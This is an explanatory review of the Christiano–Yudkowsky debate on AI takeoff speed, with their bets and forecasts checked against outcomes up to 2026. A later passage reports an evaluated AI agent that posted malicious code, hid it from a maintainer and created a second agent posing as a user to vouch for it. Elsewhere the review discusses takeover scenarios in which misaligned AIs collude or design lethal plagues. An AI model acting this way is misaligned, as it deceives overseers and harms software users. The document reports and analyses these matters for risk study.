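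Christiano applied the same reasoning to AI research. He argued that AI systems will contribute a little to improving AI, then more, and eventually as much as people do, so AI will be about as fast as human researchers when it overtakes them. If people need roughly a year to make AI twice as good, an AI that has just caught up with them will also need roughly a year. He asked why AI would overtake them only once it could double its ability in ten seconds.

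As a simple example, suppose that people working alone would double AI's ability every 12 months, that AI's contribution adds to theirs, and that this contribution doubles whenever AI's ability does.

| AI's contribution compared with people's | Months until AI's ability next doubles |
|---|---|
| One eighth | 10.7 |
| One quarter | 9.6 |
| Half | 8 |
| Equal | 6 |
| Twice | 4 |
| Four times | 2.4 |

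Progress speeds up well before AI matches human ability, so people get some warning. But once AI matches it, all the remaining doublings together take only about 15 months. An AI that doubled its ability every ten seconds would be improving about three million times as fast as one that took a year. AI could be improving that fast when it overtakes people only if it skipped all the rates in between.

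The argument assumes that people use AI for research as soon as it helps. Christiano said that if they refused or were unable to, and then one day became willing, a hard takeoff was very likely. Yudkowsky pressed him on a version of this, asking whether journal editors would prevent a foom forever if AI sped up every part of research except their approval of papers. Christiano answered that he meant the output of the whole field, including its actual bottlenecks, and that he would have been wrong if a human gatekeeper held it back permanently.

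### Whether anyone can measure progress in AI

Yudkowsky's more basic objection was that he didn't know what "about as fast as the researchers" meant. Christiano had compared the crossover to the point when human culture became as fast as biological evolution and overtook it. Yudkowsky asked when exactly in prehistory that had happened. He felt that AI had progressed faster from 2015 to 2017 than from 2018 to 2020, but admitted he couldn't say what had been faster.

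Christiano suggested two ways to measure AI progress. For almost any task, you can track how much computing power AI needs, which falls as methods improve. Or you can hold spending fixed and track the quality of the results or the revenue they bring in. Yudkowsky thought the first measure would be interesting to know but not obviously relevant to anything important. For Go, they could at least use Elo ratings, which are calculated from who beats whom, but they agreed that these ratings become unreliable far above human level.

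Christiano guessed that the hard part was combining many tasks into a single measure that anyone cared about. Yudkowsky was willing to talk about trends in a single task, since he had said that AlphaGo broke such a trend. But the crossover argument depends on a rate for AI research as a whole, and without that rate Yudkowsky had no reason to accept the argument.

### Prototypes away from the money

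Christiano expected companies to be investing trillions of dollars in AI before it became overwhelmingly powerful. He guessed that the world was then spending around $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on computer hardware research. He thought AlphaGo had leapt ahead because a large laboratory took over a problem on which individual programmers had previously led, and that nobody could get ahead of an industry that had already spent trillions in the same way. But his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if total spending went from $100 billion to a trillion in one year.

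Yudkowsky answered that AI as a whole could attract a trillion dollars while the dangerous system came from a neglected part of the field, where somebody spent a billion dollars before anyone else had spent a hundred million. The Wright brothers' aeroplane had similarly cost very little compared with what people were spending on transport.

Christiano focused on what earlier systems could do, regardless of how they were built. He argued that if the world-ending prototype could foom in a day, there would have been a system years earlier that could foom in a month, and that system would have done it first.

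The next day Yudkowsky described the disagreement using the investor Peter Thiel's idea of a "secret", something people could know but few do. He thought Christiano's picture required that no important secrets remain on the way to AGI, so that everybody knew which research would be profitable and had already invested in it. Some industries are a little like this. Chipmakers, for example, share an idea of what to improve next and make progress through many small steps. Yudkowsky accepted that AI might turn out the same way, and thought everyone would still die if it did, but he didn't see how anyone could know that in advance.

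Christiano replied some days later that making a technology valuable generally takes a lot of work, and that larger rewards attract more people to do it. Valuable secrets should therefore be rare in a big industry, though they might survive in a small one whose results weren't worth much at first. This is plausible, but it depends on how we draw the boundaries of an industry. The Wright brothers, for example, worked in the tiny field of powered flight, but they were also on the edge of the enormous transport industry. We couldn't tell from total investment in AI alone whether the first AGI would come from a small field or a big one.

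### Why no bet separated them

Yudkowsky repeated his objection that the law would stop even very useful AI from doing much for world output, and gave an example from digital money. A slightly better version of e-gold, an early online currency, would have achieved nothing, he argued, because the authorities had made e-gold illegal. Somebody had to invent Bitcoin, which could grow without the authorities' permission. Christiano listed things that people could still build, such as factories, solar panels, robots, computer chips, mining equipment and power lines. Some governments might forbid them, but he thought it unlikely that every government would.

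The argument about regulation ruled out most of the possible tests. Christiano came to understand Yudkowsky as saying that somebody might suddenly build an AI that could end the world, but probably not one that could earn a lot of money. Earnings were Christiano's only general measure of whether a technology mattered, and therefore whether a jump in it counted.

They considered several bets. Christiano predicted that the chipmaker Nvidia would lose ground to other companies that stood to gain from AI. Yudkowsky said people should be impressed if Christiano beat the market, but he had no opposing prediction, so they had nothing to bet on. They moved on to Codex. Christiano expected its income to rise quickly to something under $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky offered to bet on "literally anything else but that". Christiano wanted to bet on whether income would be above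 or below some figure, because only a large jump would surprise him more than it would surprise Yudkowsky, and a product's failure to make money would not. Yudkowsky also worried that competition would keep the income far below what the program was worth to its users.

It looked more promising to bet on whether world output would grow by 10% in a single year before any catastrophe. Christiano thought this very likely. Yudkowsky thought it would be hard, and said he would take it as a sign that Christiano's story was coming true, provided AI had clearly caused it and the world wasn't just recovering from a pandemic. But Yudkowsky could win this bet only when the world ended, while Christiano could win it in any year before then.

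Yudkowsky suspected that the talk of GDP was "probably concealing some kind of important crux", since he found it alien to care about GDP. He thought the dangerous system would be the first to find what he called the real core of generality, a compact mechanism that works across very many fields, or the first to pass the threshold at which self-improvement sustains itself. Christiano said this was the real disagreement. He found these ideas "bonkers", but said they didn't seem to imply many predictions in advance that differed from his own. He was content with a crux of that kind, but said that Yudkowsky then shouldn't claim that events so far had favoured his view over the opposing one.

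Christiano's point follows from how evidence works. The odds between two theories change only when something happens that one of them made more likely:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the event on theory 1 / probability of the event on theory 2)

If both theories give every event before the catastrophe the same probability, the fraction is always 1 and the odds never change. Yudkowsky could reply that he also believed more generally that technology is full of surprises, and that this belief gave events like AlphaGo a higher probability. But if that belief is true, surprises should be unusually common across many trends, and someone could count them before the catastrophe.

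### How long an AI would need

Cotra joined Christiano and Yudkowsky for the session of 20 and 21 September. She suggested that they take a basket of performance tests and that Yudkowsky bet that more than some number of them would improve faster than the trend. He was reluctant because, like Christiano, he would expect a trend with two years of data behind it to continue. He did predict that AI would take less and less time to go from starting to do a narrow task to surpassing the best humans at it. But he feared that Christiano would look up the past figures, find the same shortening and extrapolate it, and they would agree again.

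Christiano was exasperated. He had offered to bet on any quantity Yudkowsky chose, including ones where Yudkowsky adopted the superforecasters' numbers. Yudkowsky decided that learning to beat superforecasters in particular fields wasn't a good use of his effort.

Cotra made more progress by asking how long a foom would take. Christiano ruled out two hours and thought two years likely, while Yudkowsky wouldn't rule out anything in that range. They agreed that an AI able to foom in two years would come before one able to do it in two hours, but disagreed about whether it would clearly come more than two years earlier.

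Christiano imagined a graph of how long the best AI of the day would need to foom by itself, and guessed that the figure might halve every year. Getting from two years down to two hours takes about 13 halvings, or 13 years, so the slower AI would have finished long before anyone could build the faster one. We can also work out which AI would finish first. If the time needed is *T*<sub>0</sub> now and somebody starts an AI *t* years from now, it finishes at

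*t* + *T*<sub>0</sub> × 2<sup>−*t*</sup>

An AI that starts later works faster, but earlier ones have a head start. The first to finish is the one that needs 1/ln 2 years, which is about 1.44 years or 17 months. If the time needed halved every week instead of every year, the winner would need 1.44 weeks, or about ten days. On this picture, the length of the foom depends on how quickly the graph falls.

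The calculation assumes that every AI would eventually foom. Yudkowsky didn't think GPT-3 would, even if it had a billion times longer to think than the systems that would exist in thirty years. Cotra suggested that Yudkowsky expected the time needed to drop from infinity to a fairly small number, while Christiano expected it to drop to a fairly large number and keep falling. Christiano thought this was probably the main important disagreement. It is clearer than the disagreement over whether world output will double in four years, because it doesn't depend on regulation or sales. But nobody could observe the number in 2021, and on Yudkowsky's view it would stay infinite until nearly too late.

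### AlphaGo, architectures and brains

Christiano did change one estimate during the session. He had said that Yudkowsky overrated AlphaGo, and he first put DeepMind's best Go program about five years ahead of the earlier trend. He then recalculated in Elo points. Programs had been gaining around 200 points a year, and DeepMind's ratings put its best system about 3,200 points above the leading program of 2012. That is 16 years of progress in five, or 11 years ahead of the trend. He allowed for more powerful computers and for ratings that probably exaggerated the gap, and his best guess became ten years, which he agreed was "just a lot bigger than 5". A jump of that size is on the borderline of what AI Impacts counted as a discontinuity. Christiano still thought the jump showed what happens when a rich company enters a field where few people have worked.

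They also looked for a disagreement about what GPT-3 lacked. Christiano expected its successors to improve smoothly to human level with more computing power and routine adjustments. Yudkowsky expected reaching that level to require a large change in architecture, so Christiano named some possible changes for him to classify as large or small. By Yudkowsky's standards, large changes already seemed to be happening more than once a year, so another one wouldn't be evidence for his view. Yudkowsky said that a large change usually brings a small improvement, and Christiano then suggested comparing how far each change moved performance off the trend. Yudkowsky was getting tired by then, and they stopped soon afterwards.

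Cotra had assumed that Yudkowsky's argument from chimpanzees required a major innovation between chimpanzees and humans, but he was surer of an earlier one, which let primates gain more from bigger brains than dinosaurs or elephants could. The next day she asked why the equivalent step in AI couldn't already have happened, with the invention of neural networks or of the standard way to train them. If the decisive innovation came long before humans, the rise of humans looks more like scaling up an existing design, which is what Christiano expected AI developers to do.

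Since Christiano and Yudkowsky couldn't agree on bets, each instead said roughly what he expected and which observations would favour the other's view. Shulman, a researcher on the long-run effects of AI, added another the same evening.

| What people might observe before any catastrophe | Whose view it would favour | Who said so |
|---|---|---|
| A company gearing up to build a factory that can copy itself, including its chips and solar panels | Christiano's | Yudkowsky |
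| Spending on AGI projects passing $50 billion and heading for $10 trillion | Christiano's | Yudkowsky |
| AI that looks very capable but adds little economic value | Yudkowsky's | Christiano |
| Slow growth of the AI industry | Yudkowsky's | Christiano |
| A sharp break in how performance improves as models get larger | Yudkowsky's | Christiano |
| One discovery suddenly making AI much better at programming or competition mathematics | Yudkowsky's | Shulman |

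Yudkowsky guessed that spending of $10 trillion was perhaps 20 times more likely on Christiano's view than on his own. If spending reached that level, someone who had thought the two views equally likely should give Christiano's about 95%. The signs in the table are therefore some evidence about which view is right. But Yudkowsky did not always expect the signs that would have favoured his view. For instance, he thought slow growth in the AI industry was possible but didn't predict it.

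### Shulman on regulation and trend lines

Shulman thought AI could more than double output without any change to the law on housing or medicine, and he went through the American economy industry by industry to support this. Manufacturing was worth trillions of dollars, and robotic factories were already legal. Restaurants, shops and hotels together were worth about a trillion, finance was worth more than that, and software was worth nearly half a trillion, with almost no rules about how companies write it. Amazon used fewer robots in its warehouses than it could have because the software wasn't good enough, and regulators had been keen to allow self-driving cars.

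Yudkowsky compared this to a list of cheerful ingredients with no indication of how much disaster to add. He thought the same kind of reasoning, applied in early 2020, would have predicted that some country would rush to build vaccine factories and sell doses before American regulators approved them. Shulman replied that medicine was among the most heavily regulated industries, and that past growth figures already included a normal amount of stupidity. Shulman's survey makes it hard to believe that regulation alone would keep AI out of the economy, but it doesn't show that companies would have several years to use the AI before something stronger arrived.

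Shulman thought that broadly human-level AI would lead to an intelligence explosion in less than a year. He expected a great deal of economic value before that, from systems that were worse than people at general reasoning but had far more experience. So he took Christiano's side against Yudkowsky, though he expected a final stage that many people would call a foom.

The next day they discussed scaling laws, which describe how language models regularly improve as developers increase their size, data and computing power. These had held while the inputs grew by a factor of a hundred million or more, so Shulman was confident about the next factor of a hundred but not about the next factor of ten billion. Yudkowsky thought such trends eventually break, and stop meaning what people think they mean even sooner. Engineers had kept Moore's Law going on paper, for example, but home computers, which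 got much faster in the 1990s, hardly sped up in the 2010s. He wouldn't be very surprised if GPT-4 scored in line with the trend but didn't seem much smarter than GPT-3 in conversation. Shulman expected people's impressions to keep following the scores.

Yudkowsky conceded that GPT-3's success was noticeable evidence for Christiano's view and for that of Dario Amodei, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on the model, because they had predicted it more narrowly than he had. But he said that if GPT-4 failed to improve impressively, their theory would lose more support than it had gained.

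### Whether the Wright brothers have already flown

During the session of 22 to 24 September, Cotra explained why both men kept citing the Wright brothers. Yudkowsky compares the arrival of AGI to their first flight at Kitty Hawk, and today's AI to the earlier history of travel. Christiano thinks AI has already had its equivalent of that flight, perhaps with AlexNet in 2012, and is now in the equivalent of the decades when engineers turned a feeble prototype into an airline industry. The example can't show who is right, because they agree about what happened to aeroplanes but disagree about how far along AI is.

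The conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism, which ran from 23 September to 2 October, addressed whether such examples were relevant. Bensinger granted that the first AGI would be poor compared with later ones. But he said its power would depend on facts about computing and thought, and he couldn't see how the modest effects of the first telescope or steam engine were evidence about those facts. He argued that humans had already shown that general intelligence can take over the world, so asking how often technologies in general do so was like standing in a bookshop and worrying that most shops don't sell books.

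Shah thought the historical record mattered even when nobody knew the reasons behind it. If about one technology in twenty had made a sudden large impact, he would start with a 5% chance that AI would do the same and adjust from there. For nuclear weapons, the new physics would have been a reason to go higher. He saw nothing comparable about AI, because he had no reason to think human brains were a different kind of thing from neural networks. Bensinger agreed that an unknown common cause might explain why so few technologies have sudden large impacts, but he doubted it could justify calling a sudden AGI "bonkers".

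Yudkowsky offered a different test, arguing that gradualism, in MIRI's words, "predicts too little variation between individual humans". People's brains have nearly the same design, yet their achievements differ enormously. This bears on whether small differences in a mind can have large effects, though achievement also depends on training, luck and what other people have already discovered.

None of these sessions brought Christiano and Yudkowsky noticeably closer on takeoff. On 19 October Yudkowsky posted a result that he called "an iota of evidence" for Christiano's side. Two weeks later he said that EfficientZero, a system for learning Atari games, seemed to falsify Christiano's view of present-day AI, if the reports were true. But that last round of talks produced a bet both would accept, on when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

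## What the debaters predicted and what happened

At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the world's best school-age mathematicians have four and a half hours to solve three problems on each of two days. Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed on their bet in November 2021, and Christiano published the terms the following February in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*.

### The olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano bet their credibility, but no money, on whether an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in any year from 2022 to 2025. The AI had to be built before that year's contest and work within the contestants' time limits. Yudkowsky would win if an AI succeeded. He put the probability above 16%, and Christiano put it below 8%. Christiano also put the probability of an AI solving the hardest problem in any of those contests below 4%.

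At first Christiano thought a gold medal was well over five years away. The same week, he looked up old problems and medal cutoffs and raised his estimate of the chance of a gold medal, because an AI might get lucky in a year with several easy problems. A silver or bronze medal would not have surprised him, and he would not have given Yudkowsky credit for one.

DeepMind's systems reached silver standard at the International Math Olympiad in 2024, though they needed up to three days for some problems. In a statement on the prediction market page *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano explained before the 2025 contest how he would judge the bet. He would allow no partial credit, and a company could not adjust its system after seeing the problems. That July, DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold,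 according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). OpenAI also announced a gold-level result, and Christiano confirmed that he had lost.

He was right about the hardest problem. Under his rule this was usually problem 6, which no AI solved in 2025. DeepMind's systems solved problem 6 in 2024, but that year it was an algebra problem and problem 3 was combinatorics. In such cases the rule was to use problem 3 instead, which the systems failed to solve.

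Christiano had mostly worried that a traditional theorem-proving program would have a lucky year. The systems that won were language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary English. Shortly before they won, Christiano said public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

### What a win at those odds is worth

Suppose an onlooker had thought Christiano's and Yudkowsky's views equally likely to be right. Yudkowsky gave an AI winning gold twice the probability that Christiano did, so the win raises the onlooker's confidence in Yudkowsky's view from 50% to 67%, or odds of two to one. If no AI had won gold, the odds would have moved in Christiano's favour by a factor of 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1, raising confidence in his view to only 52%. Christiano called the first change one "bit" of credit, meaning a doubling of the odds, and the second an eighth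 of a bit.

A single win is also weaker evidence if the two men could have made many bets. With eight unrelated bets at the same odds, Christiano would gain a factor of 2.07 by winning all of them. If Yudkowsky won one and lost seven, he would gain a factor of only 1.06. Christiano thought that even one bit of evidence might be too much to take from the single bet, since neither man had studied the question carefully.

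He also said in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%, because it would suggest that engineering effort and social facts limit progress more than slow, smooth scaling does. If he gave gold a probability of 8% overall, these figures imply that he thought it had a chance of about 13% in worlds heading for a hard takeoff and about 6% in the others.

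But he said the bet would hardly test his view, because theorem proving had no trend to extrapolate, few people had worked on it, and it was worth little money. His case for smooth progress is strongest where many people compete over something valuable, so he could lose the bet and keep most of his theory.

Yudkowsky had already conceded a smaller point on 26 November, when he told Christiano, "You win a Bayes point." It concerned EfficientZero, an Atari-playing system that Yudkowsky had thought might falsify Christiano's view. EfficientZero turned out to need perhaps a quarter as much play as its predecessor to reach the same level. Christiano guessed that the two previous years had brought fourfold and twofold gains, so he didn't consider another fourfold gain unusual. DeepMind also published similar results almost immediately, which weakened the impression that outsiders had overtaken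 it.

### AlphaGo and GPT-3 as evidence against Hanson

Yudkowsky claimed far more credit for earlier events. He said that AlphaGo, AlphaFold 2 and GPT-3 had refuted Hanson's picture of smooth progress through many specialised tools, and that the outcome was even further from that picture than his own view had been.

In 2008 Hanson leaned towards the view that developers would build AI from many shared parts. AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules of Go, and after three days it could beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated one of the world's best players. GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and write simple programs, although its makers had trained it only to predict text. Both systems owed much more to a general method of learning than to parts designed for each task, so Yudkowsky was right that they counted against Hanson's view.

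But they didn't count against everything Hanson had said. GPT-3 learned from hundreds of billions of words that people had written, and that is a lot of content in Hanson's sense, even though nobody entered it by hand. Other companies had comparable models within about two years, which supported Hanson's view on locality, the question he had called the real sticking point.

Events also went further than Yudkowsky expected, which is awkward for him. To use invented figures, suppose that Hanson's theory gave something like GPT-3 by 2020 a probability of 1%, Yudkowsky's gave it 5%, and a third theory, that language models would keep improving as they grew, gave it 25%. Someone who had thought the three theories equally likely should now give them about 3%, 16% and 81%. Yudkowsky's theory would be five times as likely as Hanson's, but the third would be the most likely. Yudkowsky accepted that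 others had predicted GPT-3's success more narrowly. He said in November 2021 that arguing with Hanson had left him much too conservative about how early AI would generalise.

All three systems came before anything either side would call a takeoff. In a later forum discussion, one participant objected that the old debates were mostly about the rate of progress after AI had become much more advanced than it is now. Yudkowsky had told Christiano that his more confident claims concerned that later stage too. AlphaGo can still be indirect evidence about that stage. If one compact method replaced decades of specialised work on Go, another might do the same for AI research. Someone who thinks Go was a special case, because a program can generate unlimited practice games and always determine who won, will learn much less about takeoff from AlphaGo.

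### Coding assistants, translators and chips

Christiano described the near future of programming as "crappy coding assistants, and then slightly less crappy coding assistants". That described the next few years well, but his guess about income was far too low. Income that started at $10 million in 2021 and doubled every year would have reached $160 million in 2025. By the end of that year, Anthropic's Claude Code and a rival product, Cursor, were each bringing in about $1 billion a year. Claude Code reached that level about six months after its general release.

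Yudkowsky had said he would have no right to be surprised if this technology stagnated for five years or took a massive leap in two. A forecast that broad can't be badly wrong, but no outcome can strongly support it. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and Yudkowsky gives each 10%. Christiano gives his favourite 50% and divides the rest equally, so each of the others gets about 5.6%. If Christiano's favourite comes true, the odds move five to one in his favour. If any other outcome does, they move only 1.8 to one in Yudkowsky's. The leap in income is therefore mild evidence for Yudkowsky, and it's milder still because the tools themselves were mediocre for years before they improved.

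In November 2021 Yudkowsky asked whether, in 2024, he could hire an artist who spoke no English and converse with them almost seamlessly through a machine translator. Christiano's median forecast was real-time translation about as good as that of an able bilingual person typing as fast as they could. He expected developers to get there by training a big language model and then refining it, which is roughly what happened. But he expected Google to have a fairly large lead, and by 2024 several companies' chatbots could do it. He gave Tesla a one-in-three chance of having self-driving cars in 2024. Tesla's cars still needed a supervising driver at the end of that year. These forecasts show that Christiano's expectations were sensible, but not that they were better than Yudkowsky's, because Yudkowsky gave no probabilities of his own.

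Christiano predicted that Nvidia would lag behind other companies exposed to AI, and he was wrong. He had offered the chip manufacturer TSMC as a comparison, even though he had lost much the same bet the year before. From September 2021 to the end of 2025, TSMC's share price rose to about two and a half times its starting level, and Nvidia's rose to more than eight times. He also expected competition to reduce Nvidia's markup, though he didn't say by when. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, rose from about 65% in its 2022 financial year to 75% in its 2025 financial year.

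This matters a little for takeoff, because Christiano expects large rewards to attract enough competitors to shrink a leader's advantage. But Nvidia's advantage grew while the rewards grew enormously. Yudkowsky can't claim the result as a success, because he declined to make a counter-prediction and because a company staying ahead for years is very different from one suddenly leaping ahead.

### Progress faster than nearly everyone forecast

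Christiano expected AI to move slowly through the human range on many tasks, from clearly worse than people to clearly better. Yudkowsky had long argued that a village idiot and Einstein are close together on the scale of possible minds, so an AI would not spend long between them. He has since said he was wrong about how long AI would take to get from one to the other.

AI progress has still been quick by most people's standards. In mathematics, AI reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2024, and in September 2026 it apparently solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous questions chosen in 2000. Todd (2026) recounts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd compared eighteen months of progress with his own forecasts and those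 of several groups, and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it the most.

The table lists some of these forecasts alongside one from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. *AI 2027*, published in 2025 by Kokotajlo and others, is a scenario in which takeoff comes very soon.

| Forecast | Predicted | What happened |
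|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 (Epoch AI's survey, median) | 40% | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue at the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company in September 2026 (*AI 2027*) | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
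| When AI would solve an unsolved problem such as a Millennium problem (AI researchers surveyed in December 2024, median) | About 2054 | Apparently in September 2026 |

The record is mixed. Most of the median forecasts that Epoch AI checked for 2025 were close, and the more prominent public predictions have often overestimated progress. By August 2026, AI Forecast Ledger had settled five of the public predictions it tracks, and four had failed, including one that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on measurable quantities was about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and they later raised the figure to about 75%. At 65%, the scenario's takeoff from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, though they expected other factors to slow it further.

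These surprises don't necessarily favour Yudkowsky, because progress can be rapid without being abrupt, and even steady progress will surprise someone who misreads it. Todd blames his own early errors on two such mistakes. He doubted that the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, and he treated each percentage point on a benchmark as an equal step, when a rise from 2% to 4% can be as large an advance as one from 10% to 20%.

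The best candidate for a real jump came in September 2024, when OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. On a mathematics exam that helps select the American olympiad team, o1 averaged 74%, up from 12% for OpenAI's previous model. Shulman had said a discovery that suddenly made AI much better at competition mathematics would be evidence for Yudkowsky's view, and o1 came close to that. But the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model with a similar score about four months later, so the jump did not give OpenAI a lasting lead.

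### How much AI research AI now does

Christiano's crossover argument depended on AI contributing to AI research gradually, well before it could do all of that research. When he raised this in 2021, Yudkowsky replied that AI doing all AI research sounded like something that happens after the end of the world.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks given to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

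These figures don't measure how much faster research goes. On the generous assumption that the tasks make up all of a researcher's work and the agents finish 46% of it instantly, the other 54% still takes as long as before, so the researcher works about 1.85 times as fast (1/0.54). People also have to check what the agents produce, and long projects may depend on the tasks the agents fail at. OpenAI itself says that humans are still central to AI development.

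Even so, this is what Christiano predicted, an AI that is useful for research but still mediocre at much of it. It fits Yudkowsky's view less well, but doesn't contradict it. Yudkowsky told Karnofsky in November 2021 that he pictured someone adding a gear, rather than turning up a dial by 50% and everything happening 50% faster. After the gear was added, things might start slowly enough that people had to keep pushing them along, and build up quickly later. At the early stage, an observer could see figures much like OpenAI's. If Christiano is right, AI's contribution will then keep rising through every intermediate level, whereas on Yudkowsky's view it may shoot upwards after some further discovery.

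### Large spending and ordinary growth

In 2021 Christiano said that by the time things got crazy, Google would be spending hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research, and total AI investment would probably run to trillions. Yudkowsky called this "pretty darn prohibited" on his own model. Spending since then has been much closer to Christiano's picture. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, together spent about $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, mostly data centres, and early in 2026 they planned to spend around $650 billion that year.

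Most of that money isn't for automating research. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. At that rate, AI use by ten thousand researchers would cost $6 billion a year. Computing power for their experiments would add to this, but the total would probably still be well short of hundreds of billions of dollars at any one company.

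World growth is still on trend, as Yudkowsky expected, with output up by a little over 3% in 2025. Todd found no large effects of AI on output or employment by October 2026. This isn't surprising, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue of $100 billion a year is less than 0.1% of world output. It would have to double about seven times to reach 10%, which would take seven years at one doubling a year, or a little over two years at one every four months.

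Ordinary growth therefore fits both views for now, but it fits Christiano's only if human-level AI is still several years away. In 2021, Kokotajlo reasoned that if AI reached human level in 2030, a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense would require the world economy to have doubled between 2025 and 2028, and probably to be speeding up already. He recalled Christiano saying that if such AI came within ten years, takeoff would probably be fast.

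In November 2026, Christiano spoke of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. For a four-year doubling of world output to finish by late 2029, it must have started by late 2025. If output grew by 3% in the first of those years, it would have to grow by about 25% in each of the other three. Without such a boom, a takeover on that schedule would come before any four-year doubling, even if AI research had sped up gradually.

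## Whether a view of takeoff settles a view of the risk

Christiano defended gradual takeoff against Yudkowsky for years, yet he now sounds almost as alarmed as Yudkowsky. That suggests people can disagree about takeoff and still agree about the danger. Cotra thinks the two beliefs usually go together. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, she writes that the rate at which AI will speed up physical technology has "always been at the heart of the disagreement". She recalls that a decade ago people argued about whether AGI was twenty years away or more than a century. Many of today's sceptics expect AGI within ten years, and some think it is already here. They aren't worried because they expect it to do little more than keep rich economies growing at about 2% a year.

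In October 2025 Cotra told the podcaster Rob Wiblin that the people most worried about AI tend to be the ones who think it will speed up science and technology the most. She put mainstream economists at one end, who expect 2050 to differ from today about as much as today differs from 2000. She put *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares, at the other. She said they expect somebody to build, rather suddenly, an AI that is to us as we are to mice.

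The correlation is Cotra's impression, and it might arise partly because worried people look for ways AI could become dangerous quickly. But it makes sense, because someone who expects 25 ordinary years of progress by 2050 has little reason to fear that AI will seize control of the world before then. Expecting rapid change may be nearly necessary for expecting a takeover, but a view of takeoff would settle a view of the risk only if expecting rapid change were also sufficient.

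Hanson also tied the risk to takeoff in *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*, a post from August 2017 that compared advanced AI to organisations. Firms, cities and nations are already more powerful than individual people, and in his view smarter, yet none has destroyed the world. Outsiders keep them in check through law, competition, social norms and politics, rather than by approving their decisions or studying their motives. They leave internal management to the owners, who lose money and face retaliation if things get out of hand. Hanson saw no reason why this shouldn't work for AI too, unless one small team's system could become more powerful than the rest of the world put together within hours or months. He concluded that anyone who thinks that unlikely should see much less value in working on AI risk now.

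He allowed one other motive for concern, the wish that people alive today keep tight control over all later generations, biological or artificial. He thought such control would be very hard to achieve and not obviously worth it. This exception is broad, because anyone who would count a gradual, lawful takeover by machines as a catastrophe has a reason to worry about every kind of takeoff.

When Cotra discusses takeoff speed, she is asking how fast progress will be, while Hanson is asking whether it will be concentrated in one place. He stressed that believing in a local takeoff requires more than believing that smart machines will make the whole world innovate much faster. He does expect a fast takeoff by Cotra's measure.

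Hanson's conclusion is also about when to act. In 2019 he told AI Impacts, in *Conversation with Robin Hanson on AI risk and forecasting*, that concrete signs of trouble would appear before it was too late, so it made sense to save resources until people understood the problem better. *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, a reply to his 2017 post, suggested that the signs that would justify starting work might already have appeared. It also gave Christiano as an example of someone who doubted foom but still thought alignment work was urgent.

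### From speed to danger

Four premises connect the speed of takeoff to the size of the danger, or to what people should do about it:

1. In a faster takeoff, a lead of a few months gives the leader more power over everyone else.
2. In a faster takeoff, people see fewer warnings while they can still act on them.
3. In a faster takeoff, people have less time to correct mistakes.
4. In a faster takeoff, people gain more by slowing AI down.

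Cotra applies the first to AI systems as well as to countries. She thinks misaligned AIs could drive humanity extinct if they could easily design both a plague that killed everyone and machines that kept the AIs running afterwards. The premise is sound within limits, but a takeover may not require one AI to be ahead of the others. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that AIs that kept pace with one another could still agree to push people aside.

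Warnings help only if somebody responds to them. *Sock puppets* (Field, 2026) reports an example that Christiano gave in Toronto that November. During a safety evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent running Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on the software site GitHub. When a human maintainer got in its way, it hid what it had done and created a second agent, which posed as a user and vouched for the code. This is close to what Carlsmith meant by a warning shot. It came early enough for people to act, but AI development continued.

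The third premise depends on what kind of mistake people make. If it takes 18 months to understand and fix a fault, a three-year takeoff allows two attempts and a three-week takeoff allows none. But extra time doesn't help after a mistake that leaves the AI in control. Much of the 2025 dispute over Yudkowsky and Soares's book was about whether the decisive mistake would be of that kind.

Cotra argues that slowing down could give people a year or two to get used to the technology of 2100 before they had to deal with that of 2200. Rapid progress makes such a slowdown valuable, but it can also make slowing down difficult. In the podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano worries that a company that held back a very powerful AI for safety reasons would probably lose it to thieves, or lose the methods for building it.

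People who expect a gradual takeoff can also disagree about when to slow down. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2023 that many people at the company thought it safest for AGI to come soon and takeoff to be slow, partly because an early start would leave less spare computing power for a sudden jump later. A six-month pause today that made the eventual takeoff three months shorter would be worthwhile only if a month now were worth more than half as much as a month during takeoff. Someone who thinks researchers will learn most from the powerful systems of the takeoff may reject such a pause, even if they are as worried about AI as someone who supports it.

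### People who break the pattern

Hanson is the clearest exception to Cotra's rule. He accepts most of what she says about speed and expects explosive growth, but he thinks ordinary institutions would survive it and puts the chance of catastrophe below 1%.

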